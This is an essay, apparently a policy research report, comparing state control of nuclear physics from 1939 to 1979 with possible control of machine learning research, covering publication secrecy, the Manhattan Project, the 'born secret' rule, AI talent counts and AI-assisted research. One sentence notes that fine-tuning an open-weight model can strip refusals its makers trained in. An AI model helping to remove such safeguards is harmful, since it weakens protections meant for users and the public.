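# Could a State Control Machine Learning Research the Way It Controlled Nuclear Physics?

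## What state control of nuclear science consisted of

Nuclear physics was an open, international science until the United States put it under state control during the Second World War. Could a government do the same with machine learning, the branch of computer science that produced today's AI systems by having programs learn from data? People in the field work for many companies in many countries, and they have published most of its basic methods.

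In a state-controlled research programme, the government decides who may work, what they may share and who may use the equipment, whether or not it employs the scientists. It can control people by vetting them, hiring them or making it hard for them to leave, and knowledge by classifying documents or stopping publication. It can also control materials and machines, which for a bomb meant uranium, reactors and separation plants and for AI would mean computer chips. Finally, it can control places by fencing off the work and deciding who may enter. Between 1939 and 1979 Americans tried several combinations of these controls, beginning with knowledge alone.

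### The attempt to stop publication, 1939–40

In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, in Germany, found that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus, which physicists named fission. If each split released more neutrons, those could split more nuclei, and the chain reaction might drive a power station or a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York with no job, had been thinking about chain reactions since 1933 and had already persuaded the British government to keep his patent on the idea secret. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976) uses letters, cables and interviews to reconstruct what Szilard did next.

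Leo Szilard first took the idea of withholding results to Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, who answered "Nuts!" On 2 February 1939 Szilard raised it in a letter to Frédéric Joliot, whose team in Paris was also investigating whether fission releases neutrons. He made no definite request but promised to cable if the Americans agreed on anything. No cable came, and in March the French team published its finding that fission does release neutrons. By then the Columbia group had the same result. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review*, the main American journal, on 16 March, the day after German troops marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia. After a long argument, in which Fermi agreed to abide by the majority, they asked the journal to delay publication.

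At the end of March, Szilard and his friends cabled a plan to Paris. Physicists would keep sending papers to journals to establish the date of each discovery, but the journals would delay printing them. Manuscripts would circulate among cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark. Leading British physicists promised support. Niels Bohr thought it would be difficult if not impossible to keep important results from military experts, but he went along. A rival group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington also agreed.

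Joliot refused. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official American account of 1945, attributes this to a single letter that had appeared in the *Physical Review* before all the Americans had joined the agreement. Weart gives more reasons, which make the refusal look much less accidental. Joliot believed in the international fellowship of scientists. His team found it hard to believe that everyone would keep an unprecedented pact whose only visible sponsors were two refugees on the edge of the Columbia physics community. They needed to publish first to get money for nuclear power, and they doubted that privately circulated papers would stay out of Germany and the Soviet Union. An American news release had also led them to think, wrongly, that the main facts were already public.

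On 7 April the French sent *Nature* their estimate that each fission releases between three and four neutrons (the true figure is about two and a half), and the journal printed it on 22 April. This one laboratory's refusal to withhold its results was enough to alert scientists in other countries. In Britain George Thomson decided to warn his government, and in Germany two separate groups of scientists wrote to ministries in Berlin.

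The second attempt went better, largely because the war had started. In February 1940 Szilard held back a paper on reactor design. George Pegram, who looked after the Columbia group, asked Fermi to keep quiet about a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which meant that graphite could serve as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor. Szilard also persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to delay a paper that in effect described how to make plutonium. But in June two Berkeley physicists, who had not seen the connection with fission, published a letter in the *Physical Review* on neptunium, the step before plutonium. The protests that followed helped Gregory Breit, a physicist at Wisconsin, set up a committee under the National Research Council. Editors sent the committee any doubtful paper on fission, its members read the paper, and Breit told the editor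 whether to print it. No law required this, but within a few weeks the arrangement covered the whole country. According to the Smyth Report, the papers eventually stopped coming because war work had absorbed most American physicists.

The secrecy may have mattered less than Weart suggests. He thinks publication of the carbon measurement might conceivably have changed the course of the war, since German scientists measured carbon wrongly, gave up on graphite and turned to heavy water, of which they never had enough. But *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) points out that Soviet physicists published a correct assessment of graphite in the *Physical Review* in 1940, and the Germans still never found their mistake. A paper with Fermi's name on it might have got more attention, but open publication did not guarantee that a rival would notice. The secrecy also gave information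 away. In 1940 Soviet scientists worked out that the Americans must be building a bomb, because the names of well-known physicists and chemists had begun to disappear from the journals.

### The Manhattan Project

Until late 1942 the American government spent very little on fission. Ord puts the total for the first three years of official interest at $15 million, against about $1.8 billion for the next three, the period of the Manhattan Project proper, after the Army had taken charge under General Leslie Groves. The project had 125,310 employees at its peak in June 1944, according to a personnel report that Wellerstein (2013) found for *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* Turnover was so high that, by Wellerstein's estimate, around half a million people, or about one American in 250, worked on the bomb before the war ended.

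Three sites did most of the work. Ord's breakdown of the cost shows how unequal they were.

| Site | Work | Share of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | Separating uranium-235, the rare form that a uranium bomb needs | 60% |
| Hanford, Washington | Making plutonium in reactors | 20% |
| Los Alamos, New Mexico | Designing the bombs | 4% |

Theoretical and experimental science came to about 8% of the total. The chemist Ashutosh Jogalekar points out in Scientific American's *Why we need to stop comparing every Big Science project* that physicists had worked out the essentials of fission theory by the summer of 1942, and that most of what followed was engineering and chemistry, with industrial firms such as DuPont building and running plants. The hard part was producing the material. Uranium-235 makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium and is chemically identical to the rest, so separating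 it took factories on a scale nobody had built before. Even a physicist who knew everything about the bomb could not make one without such a factory or a reactor to make plutonium.

State control was strongest over the plants and the uranium ore. The government paid for the plants, chose their sites and guarded them. It also worked with Britain to secure the ore, and by the end of the war the two countries controlled about 90% of the world's high-grade uranium. Ord adds that low-grade ore is too common for such a monopoly to last.

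The state had limited control over people. Construction workers at Hanford left at an average rate of 20% a month, and three resigned for every one dismissed. Most employees did not know what they were making, and even at Los Alamos the security officers wanted compartmentalisation, which means giving each worker only the information needed for their task. The scientists were harder to replace. Ord's report cites an estimate of 6,000 to 10,000 of them across the country, and argues that no government could have found many more top scientists before the war ended, whatever it paid. The United States had plenty partly because it had many well-funded universities and partly because Hitler had driven Jewish scientists out of Europe. The war also gave them a reason to come. A peacetime government would have to offer another inducement or compel them.

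Secrecy had mixed results. In *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project*, published by the Federation of American Scientists, Wellerstein describes how officials deliberately kept Congress in the dark, so that the cost could rise from an estimated $400 million to about $2 billion without a public debate, while Soviet spies got deep into the project. Using the bomb also inevitably revealed that it worked. Governments had hesitated over the expense because they could not be sure of this, and after Hiroshima the Soviet Union scaled up its programme at once.

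Groves expected scientists to take what they knew with them when they left. He therefore commissioned the Smyth Report, released on 12 August 1945, to define what they could discuss and make it easier to prosecute anyone who said more. The first printing included a sentence on reactor poisoning, which he had meant to exclude. The second omitted it, and Soviet readers who compared the two printings line by line learned from the omission that the subject was important.

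### Restricted Data and the "born secret" rule

After the war Congress had to decide which of these controls to keep. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report, a plan circulating in 1946, would have put atomic energy under an international system. *Liminal 1946* (2013), a chronology on Wellerstein's blog, describes the plan as explicitly about physical control of materials, not secrecy. Senator Brien McMahon's domestic bill also began quite liberally. Its section on information, titled "Dissemination of Information", called for release as freely as foreign and domestic policy allowed. Wikipedia's *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* recounts that a section called "Control of Information" had replaced it by the time the bill reached President Truman on 1 August. The change was made in committee in April.

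The resulting Act moved the whole enterprise from the Army to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission. The Act had separate sections on production plants and on fissionable material, which can sustain a chain reaction. As worded in *Public Law 235* (1951), it barred anyone from possessing or transferring such material without the Commission's authority.

The Act created a new legal category of knowledge, Restricted Data. It covers all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, and using that material to generate power, until the government decides to release them. Lawyers call Restricted Data "born secret" because it is secret from the moment it exists, whoever produces it, whereas ordinary government information is open until an official makes it secret. Quist notes in *Security Classification of Information* that all atomic information inside the Manhattan Project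 was already "born classified" during the war. The Act extended this rule from the project's staff to everyone in the country. Wellerstein told D'Agostino (2021), in an interview for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, that about three people probably wrote and proofread the Restricted Data clause.

Zhang and Henderson's *AI "Born Secret"?* describes how the revised Atomic Energy Act of 1954 restricts nuclear information. Communicating Restricted Data is a crime if the person intends to injure the United States or has reason to believe the data will be used to injure it. The Attorney General can also ask a court to stop someone who is about to do this. The law applies even to a person who has never seen a classified document. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed a nuclear weapon on paper from public information, and the government classified his work.

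The best-known test of the born-secret rule came in 1979, when the Department of Energy sued to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Howard Morland had written it using open sources and interviews with scientists and Department employees. In *United States v. The Progressive*, the government accepted that the nuclear science was in the public domain, but argued that the article was dangerous because it set out certain concepts together for the first time. The judge, with some apprehension, granted a preliminary injunction. The government dropped the case later that year, after similar material had appeared elsewhere, and the magazine published the article. No appeals court ever ruled on whether the rule is constitutional. The Federation of American Scientists calls it constitutionally questionable and says it was most recently applied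 to privately produced information in 2001.

So the rule could delay a determined outsider and could probably frighten off a less determined one, but it could not stop people from working things out. Wellerstein thinks this mattered less than officials feared, because countries that tried to get the bomb seldom succeeded or failed because of information that could be written down. Money, politics, treaties and sabotage explain more. Turning a written design into a weapon takes skilled workers and a very large plant. He allows that secrecy may still have made the work slower and more expensive, though he thinks evidence for that is hard to find.

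He also mentions computer viruses as an exception, because the written code is the finished technology. Model weights, the file of numbers that training produces, are closer to a virus than to a blueprint, because anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model. An algorithmic secret, an unpublished method that makes a model better or cheaper to train, is more like nuclear design information, because whoever has it must still train the model.

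### The proposals for an AI Manhattan Project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for nuclear-style control of AI in *Situational Awareness* (2024), a series of essays. He expected AI to be able to do the work of AI researchers within a few years, and thought the leading American companies were protecting the technology no better than ordinary start-ups protect their software. He thought China could steal the models' weights or pick up algorithmic secrets at parties in San Francisco. He estimated that having those secrets was equivalent to having at least ten times as much computing power.

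His remedies cover all four objects of control. Staff would undergo intensive vetting and constant monitoring and would have "substantially reduced freedoms to leave". Each would know only part of the work. Researchers would work in sealed rooms like those intelligence agencies use, and the data centres would be disconnected from outside networks and protected like a secure military base. Several people would have to approve any code before it ran. He thought this feasible partly because only dozens of people at a company need to know the details of a given breakthrough. Private firms could take the early steps, but he argued that only a government can vet people so deeply and threaten them with prison for leaks.

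Aschenbrenner cites the precedent of Szilard, who urged secrecy, was rebuffed by most of his colleagues, and turned out to be right. The history gives some support to this comparison, since the physicists did quickly change their minds. It gives less support to his claim that only something like a government project can bring the risk of theft down to a few per cent. That figure comes from one unnamed security expert, and the Manhattan Project lost its central secrets to Soviet spies despite having an army to guard it. Aschenbrenner concedes that the government's record on security is imperfect.

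In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" advanced AI. The resemblance to Aschenbrenner's plan is partly just in the wording. He was chiefly worried about theft, while the Commission described a race, and a government can fund a race without deciding who may publish or resign. Other officials have used the comparison even more loosely. Chris Wright, the Secretary of Energy, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025, and the White House has since linked its Genesis Mission, a federal AI programme, to the Manhattan Project.

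In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) argues that analogies between AI and nuclear weapons are misdirecting policy. She finds them useful in one respect, as a reminder of how much can depend on one person, whether a president with the authority to launch missiles or the head of a company deciding to release a model. But a launch does harm directly, while a released model does harm later, through other people who use it for their own purposes. Nuclear weapons have no counterpart to a public release. In her view, the government needs time and space to deal with the threats from advanced AI, which is close to the opposite of a race.

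Other critics point to private ownership. Poneman (2024), in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*, observes that the main actors, the intellectual property and the investment are all in private hands, and concludes that it is too late for governments to monopolise AI's development. The historian Adam Tooze made a similar point in Caixin's *不，人工智能竞赛不是当代的“曼哈顿计划”* ("No, the AI race is not today's Manhattan Project", October 2026), arguing that AI came out of the private sector, from the technical and commercial logic behind search engines and advertising. Private ownership is a real obstacle to state control, though not obviously a decisive one. Private contractors built and ran much of the Manhattan Project, but it was a state programme because the government paid for the work and decided who could know about it.

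Whether the nuclear arrangement could work for machine learning depends largely on three claimed differences between the two fields. First, if useful machine learning research takes less training than bomb physics did, a government would have far more than 10,000 people to watch. Second, researchers now work for rival companies and universities in many countries, and any of them could refuse to cooperate, as Joliot did. Third, machine learning depends on compute, the computing power used to train, test and run AI models, and this may favour the state. Frontier AI, the most capable models at a given time, takes very large numbers of specialised chips. A government that controlled those chips might have something like the control that Oak Ridge and Hanford gave the US government, with less need to control the people.

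## How much skill the work takes

The skill threshold of a piece of work is the least training and experience a person or small team needs to do it. In machine learning, the threshold depends on whether someone is using a model, adapting one, reproducing a published method, training a model close to the frontier or finding a new method there. Machine learning can seem to have a lower threshold than bomb physics because so many people now work with AI, but most of them do nothing like the work of building a frontier model.

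### Five tasks in machine learning

Using a model takes no training in the field, since the user types a request in ordinary language, but judging the answer can take a good deal of it. Head Topics' *AI生成論文のIEEE Access投稿失敗と科学プロセスの変革* ("AI-written papers fail at IEEE Access, and the changing scientific process") describes an experiment in which someone used more than twenty prompts to have chatbots write a scientific paper section by section, then sent it to an engineering journal. The text looked convincing, but the journal's automatic checks found references to papers that did not exist, and the journal rejected it.

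People who adapt a model usually start with an open-weight one, whose weights anyone may download. They train it a little further on new examples to teach it a subject or a style, or to remove a refusal that its makers trained into it. One competent programmer can do this with a few rented chips, and collecting good examples is often the hardest part. By 2023, helping companies train models was already a business. MosaicML, which Hanlin Tang and Naveen Rao founded in 2021, sold tools that let firms train models on their own data, and the Kempner Institute at Harvard reported that the data company Databricks was buying it for roughly $1.3 billion.

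Reproducing a published method takes more skill. Papers leave out details, so the reader has to fill them in, write the code and work out whether a bad result comes from the method or from a bug. A graduate student in the field can often manage this at small scale. In January 2025, days after the Chinese company DeepSeek published the method behind its R1 reasoning model, Berkeley doctoral student Jiayi Pan and a few colleagues reproduced the method's central effect in a small model that played a number game. The computing cost about $30. They had a working example of the method, but not a model comparable to R1.

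Training a model close to the frontier takes an organisation. In ChinaTalk's *What it takes to compete in AI*, Shawn Wang lists the basic ingredients as data, GPUs (the chips that do the arithmetic) and talented people to operate them. Rao, by then head of AI at Databricks, explained in The Verge's *The AI talent wars are just getting started* (2024) that scaling up a model also depends on people who build software and cloud infrastructure, whom he would not call AI talent as such. To show how much experience can be worth, he described a former colleague, arguably the best GPU programmer in the world, whose code at OpenAI handles every answer its models give. He estimated the saving from this man's work at $4 billion.

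A newcomer with enough money can buy this experience. Rao pointed out that Meta had started years after OpenAI and Anthropic and had basically caught up, and that Elon Musk's company xAI had done so extremely fast. He thought this was because models had essentially stopped improving, but they have kept improving since. Recruitment is a better explanation, since both companies could hire people who had already done the work elsewhere. Their success is therefore weak evidence of what a team of beginners could do.

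Finding new methods at the frontier seems to be the scarcest skill. Rao saw the supply of infrastructure staff growing but compared the search for top researchers to "looking for LeBron James". His example was Noam Shazeer, whom Google had just hired back at great expense. Shazeer co-invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models. A single researcher's idea can change a company's whole product, and Rao could think of few earlier parallels outside semiconductors. The researcher still needs a team to test the idea in a large training run.

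### Bomb design by beginners

Newcomers could do some parts of bomb physics too. In 1964 the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory at Livermore, California, which designed nuclear weapons, began testing whether a few capable physicists with no access to secrets could produce a credible design. American analysts then worried about the "Nth country", the next state to get the bomb after the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019) dates the project from May 1964 to April 1967 and describes the participants as having little or no experience of nuclear physics.

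The National Security Archive (2025), a research group in Washington that has published the declassified records, gives the fullest account. David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who both had new doctorates, began the work. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966. They could read anything unclassified and ask for unclassified help with computing. They had to keep away from classified information, but the laboratory gave them security clearances because any design they produced would be Restricted Data under the born-secret rule. They could communicate with the committee overseeing them only in writing, because the managers feared that an expert's look of surprise would show the researchers whether they were on the right track.

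Their task was to design a weapon with a "militarily significant" yield that a small country could build in small numbers. They chose plutonium implosion, the type used on Nagasaki, over the simpler type used on Hiroshima, partly because it had more potential for development and partly because they found it more interesting. They admitted that they could have finished the simpler design much sooner, and two Livermore reviewers remarked that a real government might have cared more about quick results. The group had a first complete design by the end of 1965 and a final report in December 1966, after about three person-years of work. A machine shop could apparently have made the device from their description. It would have fitted in an aeroplane or a truck but not on a missile.

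The three men's bomb was less certain to explode as intended than most retellings suggest. James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the project's report, told audiences that the experiment had succeeded, and Dobson remembered him saying that the blast would have been of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima. Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, found doubts in the surviving passages of the censored report. Livermore's calculations, made with programs the three men did not have, disagreed with some of their numbers, and the reviewers thought confidence in the expected yield was unwarranted. Wellerstein's hunch is that the yield, if any, would have been a few kilotons at most. He would expect more from three advanced physicists with relevant experience and some knowledge of engineering and chemistry.

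When someone at a briefing asked whether any three physicists could have produced the design, Frank suggested not, since all three participants were in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. So the experiment puts the threshold for a detailed and plausible design at about three very good PhD physicists with a library and a computer. It does not show that they could know whether their bomb would work.

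The threshold seems lower still in the case of John Aristotle Phillips, the Princeton undergraduate who designed a bomb on paper in 1976. Phillips called himself an average or below-average physics student. Zhang and Henderson quote his argument that if he could design a bomb, "almost any intelligent person could", so the government would have to guard plutonium better. Wellerstein notes that critics made the same objection to his design as to the Livermore one, that nobody could be confident it would work without a test.

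Phillips was right about the obstacle, since plutonium was the major expense of the weapon. The Livermore group's report estimated that a country wanting 50 kilograms of it would need a 200-megawatt reactor and processing plants for uranium and plutonium. A typical estimate for such a facility was $60 million, plus about $10 million a year for fuel and the salaries of several hundred people. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis starts his list of what a country needs with enriched uranium or plutonium. The list also includes physicists, chemists, specialists in materials and electronics, processing plants, money, a test site and institutions that can manage a large construction project.

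These cases suggest that the two fields differ less than they first seem to. In both, a talented student can do a respectable version of the intellectual work from published sources. The fields differ more in how a beginner finds out about mistakes. American and Soviet designers trusted their equations because they had calibrated them against thousands of test explosions, which nobody could repeat privately. A student of machine learning can try an idea on a small model and often has a result the same day. These experiments are cheap enough that people can progress from using models to reproducing methods without anyone's permission. Experiments become expensive near the frontier, where a test may need a very large number of chips.

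### What practice teaches

Tacit knowledge is know-how gained by practice that is hard to write down. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*, following the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, defines it as knowledge that nobody has put into words, and perhaps nobody can. People can put explicit knowledge into words or symbols, so they can store and copy it in documents or computer files.

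MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, used the history of nuclear programmes and weapons designers' recollections to argue that tacit knowledge is crucial to making a bomb. They concluded that if design work stopped and no younger designers learned from the old ones, nuclear weapons would in an important, though qualified, sense have been uninvented. The documents would still exist, but people using them would be doing something closer to reinventing the bomb than to copying it.

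The physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy, according to an article in The Independent. Physicists at first expected that the only difficulty would be producing the plutonium or enriched uranium. But Los Alamos ended up needing several thousand staff, many of them for engineering tasks that the physicists had underestimated. Producing the material still cost far more than designing the bomb, but the design took more skill than people who understood the theory had expected.

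In the Nth Country Experiment, three newcomers got a long way towards designing a bomb without talking to a designer, which seems to count against MacKenzie and Spinardi. But they produced only a paper design, and they had advantages over the wartime scientists: they knew that a bomb was possible and could read two decades of literature on explosives, reactors and nuclear physics. Frank did not think the experiment showed that experience was unimportant. In his briefings he cited the common post-war belief in a secret that someone could pass to another country on a few pieces of paper. He argued that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but that understanding was much harder to pass on.

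Machine learning has a close counterpart to the raised eyebrow that worried the managers at Livermore. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, an essay on what early atomic spying might teach people concerned with AI, quotes the researcher Andrej Karpathy on how doctoral students acquire "taste", the sense of which problems are worth working on. A student proposes an idea and watches the adviser's face, which either contorts or lights up. After some years, the student can make the same judgements alone. The essay also cites Rohin Shah, who found that advanced doctoral students at Berkeley had much better taste than beginners, and professors had better taste still.

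Large training runs call for a more practical kind of tacit knowledge, such as knowing which data to include. The writer Gwern Branwen expects bigger versions of existing methods to be enough for transformative AI, but he still warns anyone copying such work to "never underestimate the amount of tweaking and special sauce it takes".

How well tacit knowledge protects a leading programme depends on the rival. A team that has never trained a large model has years of learning ahead of it, while one that has trained several may lack only some details. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* leaves open whether the best researchers have noticeably better taste than their nearest competitors, and nobody seems to have measured the difference. If the gap is small, tacit knowledge will keep out beginners but do little to hold back an experienced competitor.

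### Hundreds or hundreds of thousands

Industry estimates of how many people can do the work vary widely. In March 2024 Rao told the *Wall Street Journal*, in a passage reproduced in Slashdot's *The AI Boom is Sending Silicon Valley's Talent Wars To New Extremes* (2024), that there might be only a couple of hundred qualified people. He meant people who had trained large language models from scratch or could help solve hard problems such as hallucination, the tendency of models to make things up. That December The Verge asked him whether fewer than 1,000 researchers could build a new frontier model, and he agreed.

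Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, gave a far larger number in an August 2025 interview with CNBC. He thought there were "many thousands of people that we could find" and probably tens or hundreds of thousands in the world capable of making the key discoveries (Ma, 2025, *Sam Altman says the AI talent war is a bet*). He also described companies' spending on talent as a bet that a "medium-sized handful of people" would find the few ideas still missing on the way to superintelligence.

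The two men disagree less than it seems from their estimates, because they were counting different groups. Rao was counting mainly people with a record that a recruiter can check, who already have the tacit knowledge. Altman was counting people able to make a discovery, including those who have never worked on a large training run and whom no company has noticed. There could be a few hundred people in the first group and a hundred thousand in the second.

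Neither Rao nor Altman gave a method, and both had an interest in the answer. Rao was competing for scarce recruits and had reason to explain why his company paid so much. Altman was losing staff to Meta, which by his account had offered some of them signing bonuses of $100 million, so it suited him to say that companies chasing "a few shiny names" were overlooking thousands of others. High pay shows that companies believe a few people are irreplaceable, but companies bidding against one another can all be wrong about that.

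A government trying to staff a programme quickly would want the few hundred people Rao counted, far fewer than the 6,000 to 10,000 scientists Ord estimates for the bomb. To stop anyone else from doing the work, it would have to consider the people Altman counted, who need only some experience and access to machines. At the top of his range, they outnumber the wartime scientists by more than ten to one.

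### When AI does the research

All these estimates assume that people supply the skill, which is now only partly true. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has changed its rules in response. According to its *Explaining the New Policies*, AI tools make it significantly easier to write papers that solve important open problems, or make progress on them, without understanding the problem or why anyone cares about it. Authors may now submit at most five papers each and must record a video explaining each one. Even with the limit, STOC's public list for 2027 has 1,665 submissions, up from about 800 in each of the previous two years.

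Machine learning has seen a bigger jump. According to the committee, submissions to ICLR, one of the field's main conferences, rose from 12,000 to 20,000 and then to 60,000 in two years. Submissions are a poor measure of skill, and the committee expects many of the extra papers to be mediocre. But if even a small part of the increase is sound work by people who could not have done it before, the number of capable people has grown faster than any university could have trained them.

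Knowing the field still helps, though. In *Where we're at*, a mailing list message, a researcher describes telling Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to carry out a study without interruptions. In about an hour, it ran experiments and wrote a paper. Judging the paper took knowledge of the field. The researcher found it boring and thin, but saw no major errors and thought it had a decent chance at several specialised conferences.

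Results have been worse without such a person. The experiment that Head Topics describes had a second round with FARS, a system of four AI agents that choose an idea, plan, experiment and write. FARS drew up a research proposal in 21 minutes and finished a paper within a day. The journal rejected this paper too, because most of its references were to preprints. Its figures also contained random dots and lines with meaningless labels. An outsider can now produce research quickly but may be unable to tell whether it is good.

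That obstacle is smaller where a machine can do the checking. Root.cz's *Důkaz významné matematické domněnky o kvantových počítačích nalezen s pomocí AI* (2026) ("Proof of an important mathematical conjecture about quantum computers found with the help of AI") reports that a system built at the company Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture in November 2026, and that the proof-checking program Lean verified the proof. The conjecture dates from 2008 and concerns when quantum computers can be exponentially faster than ordinary ones. Machine learning is partly similar, because a program can measure whether a new training method gives a better model, so an AI agent can try many ideas and keep what works. Unlike with a proof, though, each attempt uses computing power, and a method that helps a small model may fail in a large one.

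The quantum proof also shows how few people a closed programme might need. One researcher, David Turturean, led the project, developed the system, gave it the problem and checked the results. The system found a complete proof on the third day of computing. If AI can do as much for machine learning, a government could carefully choose and vet a small staff instead of gathering thousands of scientists, as the Manhattan Project did. But each member would matter more, and a government that depended on a few dozen people would find it hard to dismiss one or let one leave. Rao already thought in 2024 that individual researchers had unprecedented leverage over their employers.

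Insiders may gain more than outsiders. Turturean's system ran on an unreleased Anthropic model. An organisation that keeps its best models to itself has a stronger research assistant than anyone outside, and could pull further ahead even as skill rises generally.

A state that used models to do research would be keeping its skill in a form that people can copy. MacKenzie and Spinardi could imagine nuclear weapons being uninvented because the knowledge was in the designers' heads and would be lost if they retired without successors. When a model can do research, part of the knowledge needed for that research is in its weights. Someone who stole the weights and could run them would get much of the skill without spending years working beside experts.

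## Where the researchers are and whom they work for

Universities and companies in dozens of countries do machine learning research, but a few American and Chinese companies build most of the leading models. Controlling the people at those companies would be a much smaller job than controlling everyone in the field.

### The field

Academia produced 68.1% of AI publications in 2024, government institutions 12.4% and industry 11.5%, according to the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual collection of statistics from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). Researchers published about 258,000 English-language papers on AI that year, two and a half times as many as in 2013. NeurIPS, the largest AI conference, drew 26,380 people in 2025.

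Much work never becomes a paper. GitHub, the main website for sharing code, had about 5.6 million AI projects in 2025. Most were personal experiments, but 206,880 had stars, a mark of interest, from at least ten users. Americans ran nearly 80% of such projects in 2011 and 31.7% in 2025.

Stanford HAI also uses data from the firm Zeki, which identifies people by the papers, datasets and models they produce. Zeki found 220,520 AI authors and inventors in the United States, 50,460 in India, 48,520 in Germany, 34,370 in Britain and 31,450 in Canada. The 21 countries in the published ranking have about 523,000 in total, 42% of them in the United States. Zeki does not cover China. An American programme that reached everyone counted in the United States would therefore miss the other 58%, as well as all researchers in China.

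The number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen 89% since 2017, and 80% in the last year alone, according to the report. Its detailed data are for net flow, meaning arrivals minus departures, so part of the fall may come from people leaving. The country still gains slightly more of them than it loses.

The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (September 2026) has the fullest data on the best researchers. Damien Ma and Binyi Yang traced more than 10,000 of the 25,677 authors with papers at NeurIPS 2025 and recorded where they took their first degrees and where they now work. The table shows their results beside Stanford's counts of papers and models.

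| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| AI publications, 2024 | 7.3% | 17.8% |
| 100 most cited AI papers of 2024 | 46 | 41 |
| NeurIPS 2025 authors, by place of work | 34% | 41% |
| NeurIPS 2025 authors, by place of first degree | 13% | 57% |
| Notable AI models, 2025 | 50 | 30 |

The publication shares are the least reliable measure, because the database gives no country for 39% of papers. A paper or model with authors in both countries counts once for each. China has been catching up quickly on the other measures. In 2021 the United States led China by 64 to 33 in the most cited papers, and as recently as 2022 it employed 46% of NeurIPS authors to China's 27%.

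### The American workforce

The best recent estimate is that 519,000 people in the United States were developing AI systems in March 2026, about 0.3% of all workers. It comes from *Identifying the AI Development Workforce* (Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita, 2026), by analysts at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University. The estimate includes people who design, train, adapt, scale or deploy AI systems, but not those who only use AI tools in another job.

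Specialists read 1,023 job advertisements and marked 230 as AI development. The team then wrote more than sixty rules to label 50,000 more advertisements. Some rules checked for telling phrases, and others used a language model's answer to a question. The team used these labelled advertisements to train a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, and ran it on all 484.6 million American advertisements in a commercial database going back to 2010. On a test of 108 advertisements labelled by people, the classifier scored 91.7% on a measure that combines the share of its positives that were correct with the share of true cases it found.

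The team estimated how many people in each occupation develop AI by multiplying the number employed in it by the share of its job advertisements that were for AI development. That share was about 52% for data scientists and 94% for machine learning engineers. The method assumes that existing jobs resemble advertised ones, which nobody has tested directly for AI. In a fast-growing field, new jobs may well involve more AI than old ones, which would make the estimate too high.

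The count depends even more on the definition of an AI worker than on the method. The centre's earlier definition, based on occupation alone, would give nearly 28 million. Even the narrower count of 519,000 consists largely of data scientists and data engineers, many of whom will never work on a frontier model. A programme that tried to vet them all would spend most of its effort on people who know little worth keeping secret.

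### The frontier companies

Universities now build very few of the leading models. Of the 95 notable models that Stanford HAI lists for 2025, companies made 87, companies and universities together made five, and a university alone made one. OpenAI made the most, with 19, followed by Google with 12 and the Chinese company Alibaba with 11. Anthropic made seven and xAI five, which brings the total for these four American companies to 43. The models are selected manually, using criteria such as performance, historical importance and citations. A company that releases many versions ranks higher than one that releases a single better model, so the list is a poor guide to who is ahead, but it shows how few employers are involved.

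These employers are not very large. OpenAI had about 4,500 staff in March 2026 and planned to grow to about 8,000, according to a Financial Times report cited by Fortune (2026). Many of these companies' staff do no research. The research group Epoch AI found that 28% of OpenAI's vacancies and 31% of Anthropic's were in sales and related work. Vacancies show where a company is growing rather than what its present staff do, but they suggest that far fewer people work in research than the headcounts imply. If the other leading American companies are roughly the same size, their research and engineering staff together probably number in the low tens of thousands at most, a few per cent of the AI development workforce.

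### Nuclear physicists around 1940

That is not far above Ord's estimate of 6,000 to 10,000 scientists for the bomb. But the wider field around nuclear physics was far smaller than the one around machine learning today. In January 1940 Louis Turner, the Princeton physicist whose plutonium paper Szilard later held back, published a review of the first year's work on fission that covered about a hundred papers. Szilard's publication pact needed the consent of only a few laboratories.

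Persecution and war then brought many of these physicists to the Allied side. Fermi had left Italy in 1938 because its new racial laws threatened his Jewish wife. Hans Bethe, who had lost his post in Germany, ran the theoretical division at Los Alamos, and the Hungarian Edward Teller worked there too. Two members of Joliot's team, Hans von Halban and Lew Kowarski, escaped to England in June 1940 with the French stock of heavy water, though Joliot stayed in Paris. In Birmingham, the refugees Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls had already worked out that a uranium-235 bomb could be small enough for an aeroplane to carry. Both went to Los Alamos after Britain and the United States agreed in 1943 to combine their work.

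The American government had to make exceptions for foreign-born scientists. It classed Fermi as an enemy alien for most of 1942, while he was leading the work on the first reactor. The benefits of these exceptions usually outweighed the risks, although Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee who came with the British team, passed the bomb's design to the Soviet Union.

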